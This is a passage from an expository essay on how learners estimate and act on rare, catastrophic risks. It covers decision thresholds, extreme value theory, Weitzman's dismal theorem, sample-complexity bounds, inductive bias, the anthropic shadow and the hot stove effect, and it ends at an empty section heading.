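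None of these priors uses information about the action itself. Suppose a learner knows that 1 in 100 unfamiliar plants is dangerous, posing the same risk as the running case, and the others are harmless. The average risk of eating one is 1 in a million, so the learner should eat them all. If it also knows that one in five plants with milky sap is dangerous, the average risk for those plants is 1 in 50,000, so it should avoid them and eat the rest. At these stakes, a warning sign is worth heeding if more than one in ten of the things that carry it are dangerous.

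A learner with this prior can also change its mind sooner. If it eats a plant with milky sap 3,000 times without harm, the probability that the plant is dangerous falls from 20 to about 16 per cent. It reaches 10 per cent after about 8,100 safe exposures, which is nearly three lifetimes but far fewer than 100,000. The prior is useful because it identifies which plants to suspect, which a general belief that some plants are poisonous does not do.

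### When false alarms are worth their cost

A learner with an accurate prior will still avoid many things that would have done it no harm. In the running case, avoiding the action on 10,000 occasions gives up a benefit of 10,000 and prevents, on average, one harm of 100,000. Avoiding it was unnecessary on the other 9,999 occasions, but it was still the right policy.

Randolph Nesse, an evolutionary psychiatrist, calls this the smoke detector principle, because people accept frequent false alarms from a smoke detector so that it will warn them of a real fire. In *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018), he applies it to pain, fever, vomiting and panic. An animal that hears a noise should flee if the chance of a predator is greater than the energy used in fleeing divided by the harm of being caught, with both measured in calories. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does 10,000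 calories of harm, the threshold is 1 in 100. This assumes that fleeing prevents all of the harm; if it prevented only half, the threshold would be 1 in 50.

Nesse's conclusion that 99 per cent of such responses will be false alarms is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms depends on how well the animal can tell lions from other things. Suppose 1 noise in 1,000 comes from a lion, loudness follows a bell curve, and lions are on average two standard deviations louder than everything else. An animal that follows the rule will flee from about 1,600 of every 100,000 noises. Only 44 of those will come from lions, so 97 per cent of its alarms will be false, and it will ignore the other 56 lions because they are too quiet.

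If lions were four standard deviations louder, the animal would flee about 590 times and escape 92 of the 100 lions. Better information reduces both kinds of error, as Nesse notes, but it can take time to get. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* retells his example of an impala that hears a sound too loud for a mouse but too quiet to be certainly a lion's. The impala could investigate, but a lion might catch it first, so a fast, all-or-nothing panic response can be worthwhile despite its many mistakes.

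Error management theory, which Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, is a related argument about human judgement. When one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other, natural selection can favour a mind that is biased towards the less harmful one, even if it is wrong more often. For example, a person might judge a stranger to be more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

But a learner can be cautious without a false belief. In the running case, it can believe the true probability of 1 in 10,000 and still avoid the action because its threshold is 1 in 100,000. A learner that avoids only what it thinks is more likely than not to cause harm would have to overestimate the risk by a factor of more than 5,000 to stay safe. The two behave alike while the stakes stay the same, so observing what an animal avoids under those conditions doesn't show whether selection has changed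 its estimate of the danger or its threshold. If medicine reduced the harm from 100,000 to 1,000, the first learner could work out that the action had become worthwhile, while the second would go on avoiding it.

### Harms of unknown size

The running case sets the size of the harm at 100,000, but a learner often doesn't know how bad an outcome could be. A future flood, epidemic or market crash could be worse than any on record. Counting past events gives any larger event a probability of zero, so the learner needs an assumption about how quickly probabilities fall beyond the largest value it has seen.

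Extreme value theory supplies one. In the 1970s, August Balkema and Laurens de Haan, and independently James Pickands, proved that the tails of a very wide range of distributions approach the same family of curves. Take all the outcomes above a high cut-off and measure how far each one exceeds it. The chance that the excess is greater than x is then approximately

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ sets the unit for measuring the excess, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. When ξ is negative, the excess has a largest possible value. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), and the probability shrinks by the same factor with each additional unit. When ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly, as a power of x.

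Far above the cut-off, the chance depends heavily on the shape, ξ. Ten scale units above it, the chance is zero if ξ is −0.1, about 0.000045 if ξ is 0, and about 0.0098 if ξ is 0.3. The last two differ by a factor of more than 200.

A learner that records the size of 3,000 outcomes and treats the worst 1 per cent as the tail has 30 values from which to estimate ξ. The standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√30, or 0.18 if ξ is really 0, so the learner could get an estimate of 0.3 by chance. The largest values probably wouldn't distinguish 0 from 0.3 either, because even if ξ is 0.3, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the 30 lies more than ten units above the cut-off.

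Since 1 outcome in 100 passes the cut-off, the overall chance of an outcome at least ten scale units beyond it is about 1 in 10,000 if ξ is 0.3 and about 1 in 2.2 million if ξ is 0. If such an outcome causes a loss of 100,000, the learner should avoid the action if ξ is 0.3 and take it if ξ is 0. The shape parameter ξ also affects the average harm, because the average excess over the cut-off is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1 and infinite when ξ is 1 or more. The average excess is 1.4 scale units when ξ is 0.3 and 10 when ξ is 0.9.

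Extreme value theory is a well-justified built-in assumption about the shape of tails. It reduces an unlimited choice of curves to two numbers, and it can give a sensible probability to a flood higher than any on record. But we can't tell from the theorem how high the cut-off has to be for the approximation to be good. Applying it to a record also assumes that whatever produced the moderate extremes will produce the larger ones. If a river bursts a dam at a certain height, the smaller floods hold no information about what happens above that height.

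Many standard methods avoid the problem by assuming a thin tail from the start. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that most ordinary statistics come from theorems designed for thin tails. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), an event more than three standard deviations above the mean occurs 0.13 per cent of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021). Anyone who uses this distribution assumes that figure, whether or not any data support it.

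### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A learner's predictions can have a fat tail even if the learner is sure that the world follows a bell curve. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows this for consumption growth between now and the distant future. It assumes that growth is normally distributed, with a known mean but an unknown standard deviation. A forecaster has to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, which never rule out every large value. Averaging over the possible values turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails.

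With ten observations and the usual prior for an unknown standard deviation, the forecaster should put the chance of a result six estimated standard deviations below the mean at about 1 in 15,000. If the standard deviation were known exactly, the chance would be about 1 in a billion. More observations bring the forecaster's Student-t distribution closer to the normal distribution near the mean, but far enough out, its tails are always fatter.

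Weitzman then combined this tail with the common assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a hundredth of today's level. As the fall in log consumption gets larger, this value grows exponentially, while the Student-t probability shrinks only as a power. After any finite number of observations, the average value of an extra unit in the future is therefore infinite, and so is the amount people should be willing to give up now to secure it.

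To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor under consumption and tied its level to how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. If they value survival at 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's level, and an extra unit of consumption there is worth about 10,000 times as much as today. A 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching that floor therefore adds about 1 to the average value of an extra unit, measured relative to its value today. If they value survival at 1,000 times annual consumption, the floor is about 0.1 per cent, an extra unit is worth about 1,000,000 times as much as today, and the same chance adds about 100. Under the dismal theorem, for any fixed amount of data, the average grows without limit as the value placed on survival increases.

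The theorem depends on the prior for the standard deviation falling as a power law as the standard deviation grows. Weitzman acknowledges that a prior that falls faster than any power would make the average finite. But the average would then depend on how fast the prior fell, and the data contain almost no information about that.

### Nordhaus's reply and what remains of the theorem

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) that the theorem's conditions hold only in limited circumstances. He set out the argument again in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010). The infinite result requires an extra unit of consumption to become infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus thought absurd. Under Weitzman's assumption, people should pay $10 trillion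 to deflect an asteroid that would destroy all consumption, even if the probability of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000).

The tail must also be fat enough. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction z of its present level shrinks in proportion to z^κ, the average value of an extra unit is finite as long as η is less than κ. Weitzman's tail is fatter than this for any κ, because his power law applies to the logarithm of consumption.

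Nordhaus estimated κ from actual ten-year changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He found a κ of 4.2 for declines in general and 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for declines of more than 70 per cent. His version of the condition allows η to be as high as κ + 1, but he seems to have confused the exponent of the cumulative probability, which he measured, with that of the density. Weitzman's η of 2 gives a finite answer even under the stricter condition, but for the largest declines the margin is less than one standard error, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

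Knowledge from outside the sample can also limit the tail. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to derive an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If nobody can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts should not affect anyone's decisions, however much they add to the expected loss.

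Weitzman had answered the original critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009). He accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount, and that economists can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or limiting the value of consumption. But the finite answer then depends on where they make the cut. Even with a ceiling on temperature, the answer remains uncertain because nobody knows how much damage high temperatures would do. Several damage formulas fit the effects of mild warming about equally well but differ enormously at high temperatures.

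The infinity is therefore the weakest part of the theorem. Once an extra unit of consumption has a maximum value, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one if the thin-tailed one makes moderately severe losses more likely. But Weitzman's point about sensitivity holds wherever losses could be very large and the limit on them is uncertain. He thought few problems were like this, since most decisions put a limited amount at risk, and he warned against letting the point lead to "Hamlet-like paralysis". *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), the published version of Nordhaus's reply, concludes that no universal rule determines when cost–benefit analysis applies. An analyst has to decide case by case whether there is good reason to believe in a limit, based on physics, engineering or some other knowledge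 of how the harm arises.

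## What an inductive bias can save and what it cannot

Knowledge of how a harm arises, like any inductive bias, reduces the number of observations a learner needs, and learning theorists have calculated by how much. A good bias can remove the need for most observations, but the learner in the running case still needs about 30,000 unless the bias answers the question by itself or links the rare danger to something common.

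### Learning with no bias, and with every bias

Mitchell's 1980 argument concerns a learner with no bias. Suppose mushrooms differ only in cap colour (red or brown), whether they have a ring on the stem, and whether they have milky sap, which makes eight kinds. A learner has safely eaten six kinds and has never seen the other two. Four hypotheses fit its record, because each unseen kind could be safe or dangerous. Each unseen kind is safe under two of these hypotheses and dangerous under the other two, so a learner that weights them equally can recall what it has eaten but can't predict anything else.

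A bias breaks the tie, but Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that no bias breaks it better than any other if all possible worlds count equally. This is the no-free-lunch theorem. The table shows how many of two predictions about the unseen mushrooms each of three learners with different biases gets right.

| The unseen kinds | Predicts both safe | Predicts both dangerous | Predicts only the first dangerous |
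|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first dangerous | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second dangerous | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both dangerous | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same holds for more sophisticated methods. In cross-validation, a researcher tests several learning methods on data held back from training and keeps the best, while in "anti-cross-validation" the researcher keeps the worst. Averaged over all possible worlds, the two do equally well on unseen inputs.

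The uniform average in the No Free Lunch theorems gives every world the same weight, so six safe mushrooms provide no information about a seventh. Few people think the real world is like this, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, doesn't claim that it is. He describes the uniform average as a tool for comparing methods, and concludes that a method's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. Justifying a method therefore requires showing that the likelier worlds are ones in which it works, not just that some worlds are likelier than others.

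The theorem also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With the stakes in the running case, eating both unseen kinds loses about 100,000 on average over the four worlds, while eating neither loses nothing. Refusing both is therefore the better policy, and the result is again a learner with a uniform prior that never starts.

Finally, the theorem concerns only errors on unseen inputs. If the six familiar kinds make up 99.99 per cent of the mushrooms in the forest, a learner that simply remembers them will be wrong about at most 1 mushroom in 10,000, however it classifies the rest. Computer scientists can therefore prove guarantees about overall error without contradicting Wolpert. But a learner that meets such a guarantee can still make fatal mistakes if some of the other 0.01 per cent are deadly. Wolpert warned that a low training error, a large training set and a limited choice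 of hypotheses, even together, do not ensure a low error on unseen inputs.

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) object on philosophical grounds that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as working from data alone, with a built-in bias that must be justified once for all problems. Many standard algorithms instead take a bias as an input. For example, the same Bayesian program can use one prior for mushrooms and another for roads, and its user has to justify only the prior for the problem at hand.

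### How many examples a prior saves

To see what a prior is worth, suppose that the harm in the running case always happens in one recognisable situation, S, which makes up 1 exposure in 10,000. If a rule for sorting exposures into safe and dangerous treats S as safe, it is wrong on 1 exposure in 10,000. How many examples must a rule fit before the learner can trust that its error is smaller than that?

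Call the error ε. A rule with an error of at least ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). But a learner that considers many rules will find some bad ones that fit by luck. To allow for this, it can divide its permitted chance of being misled, δ, among the rules in proportion to their priors, so that a rule h with prior P(h) gets δ × P(h). Setting e^(−εn) equal to this share and solving for n gives

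n ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits this many examples has an error below ε. This is called an Occam bound, after the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable, because people usually give simple rules the higher priors. For an error of 1 in 10,000 and a δ of 0.05, it gives these numbers:

| Prior probability of the rule | Examples needed | Lives of 3,000 exposures |
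|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 307,000 | 102 |
| 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) | 169,000 | 56 |
| 1/2 | 37,000 | 12 |

Each time the prior is halved, the learner needs about 6,900 more examples. A learner that starts with a million equally plausible rules therefore needs only four to five times as many examples as one that starts with two. The guarantee holds even if the prior is incorrect, but a learner with a poor prior needs more examples to reach it.

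The Occam bound requires a rule that fits every example. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a more general bound for rules that make some mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss in future is at most the average loss in the training data plus

Δ × √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where Δ is the gap between the smallest and largest possible losses. High stakes make this bound very weak. With a Δ of 100,000 and a prior of 1/2, the learner needs about 18 billion exposures to bring the added term down to 1. If the rule fits every example, the Occam bound can show that missed dangers cost less than 1 per exposure after about 370,000.

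PAC-Bayes bounds have a smaller complexity term when many rules work equally well. The learner chooses at random from a set of good rules, so the term depends only on how far the prior must be narrowed to reach that set. If 1,024 of about a million equally likely rules are good, this takes 10 halvings instead of the 20 needed to single out one rule.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's 1984 standard for learning, under which a learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a rule with error at most ε. Researchers often measure the richness of the set of available rules by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of situations that the rules can label in every possible way. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Hanneke (2015) proved that about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, up to a constant factor, if one of the rules is perfect. If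 no rule is perfect, for example because the labels are noisy, the best general guarantee has ε² in place of ε, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts. In the running case, the ln(1/δ) part alone then comes to 300 million examples, ignoring constants, although this is a worst case and mild noise requires fewer.

### The floor

Most of the 37,000 examples that remain with a prior of 1/2 come from the term ln(1/δ)/ε, which doesn't contain the prior. Consider a learner that has narrowed its choice to two rules, "always safe" and "safe except in S". The two give the same answer everywhere else, so until S occurs, the learner's record is the same whichever rule is true. Its choice must be the same too, and under one of the rules that choice is wrong. The chance that n examples all miss S is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and reducing it to δ takes about

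ln(1/δ) / ε

examples. In the running case this is 30,000, the same ten lives that it takes to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm at all. A learner that tosses a coin when it hasn't seen S can get by with 23,000, because it will sometimes guess right.

More computing power does not reduce the minimum number of examples a learner needs. In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues credit Blumer and colleagues with showing that a minimum of this size applies to any nontrivial learning problem. According to *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016), it applies even to a learner that receives its examples as quantum states, each combining all possible examples.

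Ehrenfeucht and colleagues then proved that the minimum number of examples rises with the number of unconnected things a learner must learn. They imagined one common situation and a set of d rare ones that share a small total probability. Any combination of the rare ones could be dangerous, so seeing one gives no information about the others, and the learner needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε. Suppose S consists of 100 unrelated situations, each with a probability of 1 in a million. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing any particular one, the learner needs 3 million exposures, or a thousand lives.

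These results apply to a learner that must be right whichever rule is true. A learner that uses its prior to choose between the rules can act correctly with no examples. When the stakes are high, the prior only has to put the probability that S is dangerous above the decision threshold of 1 in 100,000. However, the learner will also avoid S if S is harmless, and it won't find out that S is harmless because it never enters it.

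### Tying the rare case to common ones

A learner can also avoid the floor if something it sees often is informative about something it rarely sees, for example because its model uses the same parameter for both. Suppose a boiler explodes only when its safety valve sticks and its pressure cut-off fails in the same use, and each of these happens once in 100 uses. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an explosion is 1 in 10,000. In 3,000 uses, an engineer will see about 30 failures of each part. Multiplying the two observed rates estimates the explosion risk with a relative error of about 26 per cent, compared with 180 per cent from counting explosions alone.

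All of the saving comes from assuming that the cut-off fails at the same rate whether or not the valve sticks. If rust damages both parts, the cut-off might fail in 1 of every 20 uses in which the valve sticks. The real risk of an explosion would then be 1 in 2,000 uses, five times the estimate, and more than a fifth of engineers would complete 3,000 uses without an explosion to show them that the estimate was too low.

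Invariances work in a similar way. Suppose a driverless car's camera has to detect a rare hazard that could appear at any of 100 positions in the image. A network that learns each position separately treats these as 100 unrelated situations and needs the 3 million exposures calculated above. A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, so it can pool them into one situation with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the floor falls back to 30,000 exposures. Physical laws can also tie situations together, since the same equations describe ordinary and extreme events.

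Hierarchical models link cases by treating them as members of a group. The earlier plant-eater already knew that one in five plants with milky sap is dangerous, but a hierarchical model can learn this share from the species people have tried. If 10 of 50 known species with milky sap are dangerous and the prior on the share is uniform, the probability that a 51st is dangerous is 11/52, or 21 per cent. That is well above the one-in-ten threshold for treating the sap as a warning. People can therefore learn to avoid the new species without anyone being harmed by it, although people were harmed by the ten dangerous species already known.

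### Learning a bias from related tasks

The plant example leaves open how many related cases a learner needs before it can trust what they have in common. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, answered this for a learner that faces a stream of tasks from one "environment". Recognising the letter A is one task, recognising B is another, and a program that first straightens slightly rotated characters will do better at both. The learner chooses from a family of hypothesis spaces, which are sets of possible rules, and looks for a space that contains good rules for many of the tasks it has sampled. If the space works well on enough of them, it will probably work well on new tasks from the same environment.

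For neural networks that share a set of features, Baxter proved that the number of examples needed for each task grows no faster than

a + b/n,

where a is the number needed if the right features are already known, b measures how large the choice of features is, and n is the number of tasks. Leaving constants aside, take an a of 100 and a b of 1,000. A learner with one task needs 1,100 examples. With ten tasks it needs 200 for each, and with a thousand it needs 101. To be confident that the features will also suit new tasks, it has to sample a number of tasks proportional to b. In an experiment with Bartlett, Baxter trained a measure of the distance between images on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

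The learner needs *a* examples for each task, however many tasks it samples. If the shared features leave open whether S is dangerous in a new task, *a* must be at least the floor of 30,000. Baxter's result also concerns average performance over the environment, so rare tasks pose the same difficulty as rare events within a task. If only 1 task in 10,000 contains a certain type of danger, a learner needs to sample about 30,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of including one with that danger, and features chosen without such a task may be useless for detecting it.

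### What a wrong bias costs

Under the Occam bound, underrating the true rule does fairly little harm. A learner that gives it a prior of 2⁻⁴⁰ instead of 2⁻²⁰ needs 307,000 examples instead of 169,000. Excluding the rule altogether is worse because, as Baxter notes, no amount of data can then correct the mistake.

Wilson recommends soft biases, which favour some solutions without ruling out the rest. He reports a comparison between networks with a fixed symmetry and networks with only a soft bias towards it. When the data had the symmetry exactly, as molecules do under rotation, the soft networks learned it from very little data and often did as well as the fixed ones. When the symmetry was approximate or missing, the soft networks did much better.

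The soft bias loses some of this advantage when dangers are rare, because the network needs data to overcome the bias. A network with a soft bias towards ignoring rotation will soon learn to tell 6 from 9 if its training set has plenty of both. But if only one sign changes meaning when rotated, and it appears once in 10,000 images, the training set may not include it. The network will then treat that sign much as a network with the fixed symmetry would.

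### Whether a preference for simplicity is enough

Some researchers think that one very general bias can supply most of what a learner needs. An early statement of this view, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), argues for a universal bias that would let one algorithm succeed in every interesting field. The bias rests on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Very few outputs have short programs. For a randomly chosen string of binary digits, the chance that some program at least 10 digits shorter produces it is at most 1 in 512.

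Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data are different from random data. They showed that trained networks can compress the labels of many real data sets, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They also turned tables of data, such as airline delay records, into images with one pixel for each column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks predicted well, even though a bias towards visual patterns should be useless for such data, and a bound based only on how far the networks could be compressed came close to their actual error. Even untrained language models with random weights produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

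Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions. Their networks learned functions of seven yes/no inputs, training on 64 of the 128 possible combinations and predicting the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. Networks with ordinary starting weights did well when the true function was simple. Networks with much larger starting weights did worse, although they still favoured the simplest functions over the average one by a factor of about 10²⁵.

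That factor was too small because the number of possible functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the ordinary networks, the prior probability of a function roughly halves with each extra bit, which cancels that growth. Both types of network predicted poorly when the true function was very complex.

Wolpert argues that appeals to Kolmogorov complexity don't refute his theorem because they assume a particular prior. He is right, but Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that this prior suits many real problems, which is the match between prior and problem that he asks for. Their case is convincing for average error, which they distinguish from whether a model that does well on average will fail on unusual inputs.

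### Simplicity and rare exceptions

A rare danger is often an exception to a simple rule. "Always safe" is about as short as a rule can be. "Safe except in S" also has to specify S, which takes about 13 bits if S is one of 10,000 equally common situations. If the prior halves with each bit, the longer rule starts with about one ten-thousandth of the shorter rule's weight. A learner that chooses the simplest rule consistent with its data will choose "always safe" until S occurs.

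A learner that considers both rules and the stakes will do the opposite. It puts the probability that S is dangerous at about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the threshold, so it avoids S. But it gives the same probability to each of the other 9,999 situations before it has seen them, so it avoids those too. A preference for simplicity can't single out one situation to avoid, because all 10,000 exceptions are equally simple.

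Seeing the harm once may not be enough, either. If the learner believes that 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, it can dismiss one harmful example as an error using about 10 bits, while adding the exception takes 13. Dismissing two examples would take 20 bits, so it then adds the exception. The learner needs about 47,000 exposures for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least two harmful examples, compared with 30,000 for at least one. It would need still more examples to learn a more complicated danger.

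A network need not discard exceptions in this way. Wilson stresses that a flexible model with a preference for simplicity can still fit every training example, including pure noise. It has trouble with exceptions that are missing from its training data. Mingard and colleagues' Boolean experiments offer some indirect evidence of this, because the function their ordinary networks learned most often was typically simpler than the true one. But they did not build their functions as rules with rare exceptions, so the experiments don't show how often a network would miss an exception.

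The guarantees are also too coarse to show whether a model has learned to detect rare harms. In the running case, a rule that misses every harm has an error of only 0.01 per cent, far below the margins in these guarantees. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the error of a network with millions of parameters on a standard set of small images, which is impressive for a mathematical guarantee. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 test cases to choose the best of 100 million models, its measured error would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error.

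A preference for simplicity helps when the danger follows from a simple rule that also covers common cases. In the boiler example, a model with one failure rate for the cut-off is simpler than a model with two, and it gives a good estimate of a risk the engineer has never seen. If rust attacks both parts, the simpler model is wrong, but it fits the data from ordinary uses just as well. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have long gone unsolved, because such solutions probably rely on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. It treats anything a small network can learn easily as suspect, and proposes using such a network to detect these shortcuts. That could expose a shortcut, but the engineer would still have to know about rust to suspect that the two parts fail together.

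## Fatal and irreversible events, and the gaps they leave in experience

An engineer who underestimates the risk of a boiler explosion can correct her estimate after seeing one only if she survives it. Suppose the harm in the running case is death, with the same probability and loss as before. Of 1,000 learners who set out to take the action 3,000 times, about 741 will finish, and none of them will have experienced the harm. If the risk were ten times as high, only about 50 would finish, and they would not have experienced it either.

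Pooling the survivors' records makes the problem worse. Together they contain 2.2 million safe exposures, so the rule of three would put the risk below about 1 in 741,000, low enough to approve the action. Someone who also counted the dead would find about 259 deaths in 2.6 million exposures, which gives the correct risk of 1 in 10,000.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that a similar gap affects estimates of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Nobody can find a catastrophe in Earth's past that wiped out all observers or prevented them from evolving. They called these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" and concluded that estimates based on past frequencies are systematically too low.

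The derivation is short, and Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already given it. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance of surviving it. Imagine 1,000 planets with a P of 0.5 and a Q of 0.1. On 500 of them nothing happens. The other 500 have a catastrophe, and observers survive on 50. That leaves 550 planets with someone to study the past, and on only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, will they find a catastrophe. In general, the share is

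PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Observers who took this figure of 0.09 as the probability of a catastrophe would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor approaches 1/Q as catastrophes become rarer and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković's numbers are for an eruption at least as large as that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which, according to one speculative hypothesis, left only about 1,000 people alive.

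Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, made a related argument about events that would destroy the Earth or everything around it. They argued that 4 billion years of life on Earth did not show such events to be rare, because observers can only find that their own species has survived. But if such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, since later planets would probably be destroyed before observers evolved. The Earth formed fairly late, which they took as evidence that such events are rare.

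### What survivors can infer

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. 0.09 is the frequency survivors should expect to find if they already know that P is 0.5. Real survivors know the frequency and want to estimate P. Their survival is also evidence about P, because planets with frequent catastrophes seldom have survivors.

Suppose Q, the chance of surviving an eruption, is 0.1, and geologists find one eruption in the last 11 periods. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. The probability of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14 per cent if the chance is 1 in 2 and 39 per cent if it is 1 in 11, so survival favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely under the higher chance, which is the effect that Ćirković and his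 co-authors describe. Together, survival and the record favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1.

The geologists would have got the same odds if eruptions never killed anyone. The probability of surviving n periods with eruptions in k particular ones is

p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × Q^k,

where p is the chance of an eruption. The last factor doesn't contain p, so the danger of each eruption has no effect on the estimate of how often eruptions happen.

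Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety and, unlike a human, could have seen humanity die out. Thomas argues that the Martian and a human should estimate the same risk because they know the same history. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, makes a similar point with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Her survival is evidence that she has the safer gun, so she should keep it for the next round. Players who keep their gun survive two rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about 1 time in 1,000.

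Thomas's objection also applies to Tegmark and Bostrom's argument and to estimates of the natural extinction rate based on humanity's 200,000 years of survival. He argues that in both cases a long history without extinction is ordinary evidence that the risk is low, even though nobody could have survived to observe an extinction.

The objection doesn't apply to someone who looks only for survivors. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is little or no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found such people anyway. If the researcher had chosen the ten when they were young, their survival would be good evidence. The pooled records of the 741 learners are like the sample of centenarians, while a learner's own record, followed from the start, is like the sample chosen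 young.

Thomas's analysis also assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the usual way, even when an event affects how many observers exist. Philosophers dispute this assumption. *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the shadow could return if there were many inhabited planets and people reasoned as though they were randomly picked from the observers at exactly one stage of a planet's history. The post calls that comparison group arbitrary, which seems right.

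If Thomas is right, a clean record is as informative about a fatal danger as about any other, but after one lifetime's record the decision still depends on the prior. Counting deaths also may not be the best way to estimate the risk. In an example from the discussion of *Anthropically Blind*, a player dies if every coin in a set lands on 1, but some of the coins may be unable to land on 1. Suppose there are two coins, any coin that can land on 1 does so half the time, and the player has seen each do it, though never both together. She can now work out the risk from its parts, as with the boiler, and knows that her chance of dying on the next toss is 1 in 4, however many tosses she has survived.

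### The hot stove effect

A painful but nonfatal harm can leave a different gap. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold lids as well as hot ones. Denrell and March (2001) called this kind of learning the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner that underestimates a danger keeps taking the action and gets more evidence, which tends to correct the mistake, but one that overestimates the danger stops and so never gets that evidence.

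Suppose option A always pays 0, while option B pays 2 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. A learner tries B once and then chooses whichever option has the better average so far. Half of all learners get −1, switch to A and go on believing that B loses 1. The other half get 2 and overestimate B, but they try it again, and for half of them the second result brings the average down to the correct 0.5. After two rounds, the average estimate of B across all learners is 0.125. If everyone had tried B twice, it would be 0.5.

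Denrell and March used the effect to offer another explanation for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. This behaviour can result from repeating what has worked, even in those who aren't cautious by nature. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains when a learner uses an option that looks bad less often instead of dropping it. Most Bayesian learners also end up underestimating an option's value, even though Bayesian estimates are correct when averaged over the prior.

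The hot stove effect does limited damage when dangers are rare. If the risk in the running case were only 1 in a million, the action would be worth taking, and about 3 learners in 1,000 would experience the harm in their lifetimes. Each one who then stopped would lose less than 3,000 in future benefits. The effect is a bigger problem when benefits are rare. Suppose an action subtracts 1 from the learner's total each time but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of adding 100,000, for an average gain of 9. A learner that gives up after its first loss has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering the benefit.

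### Mistakes that cannot be undone

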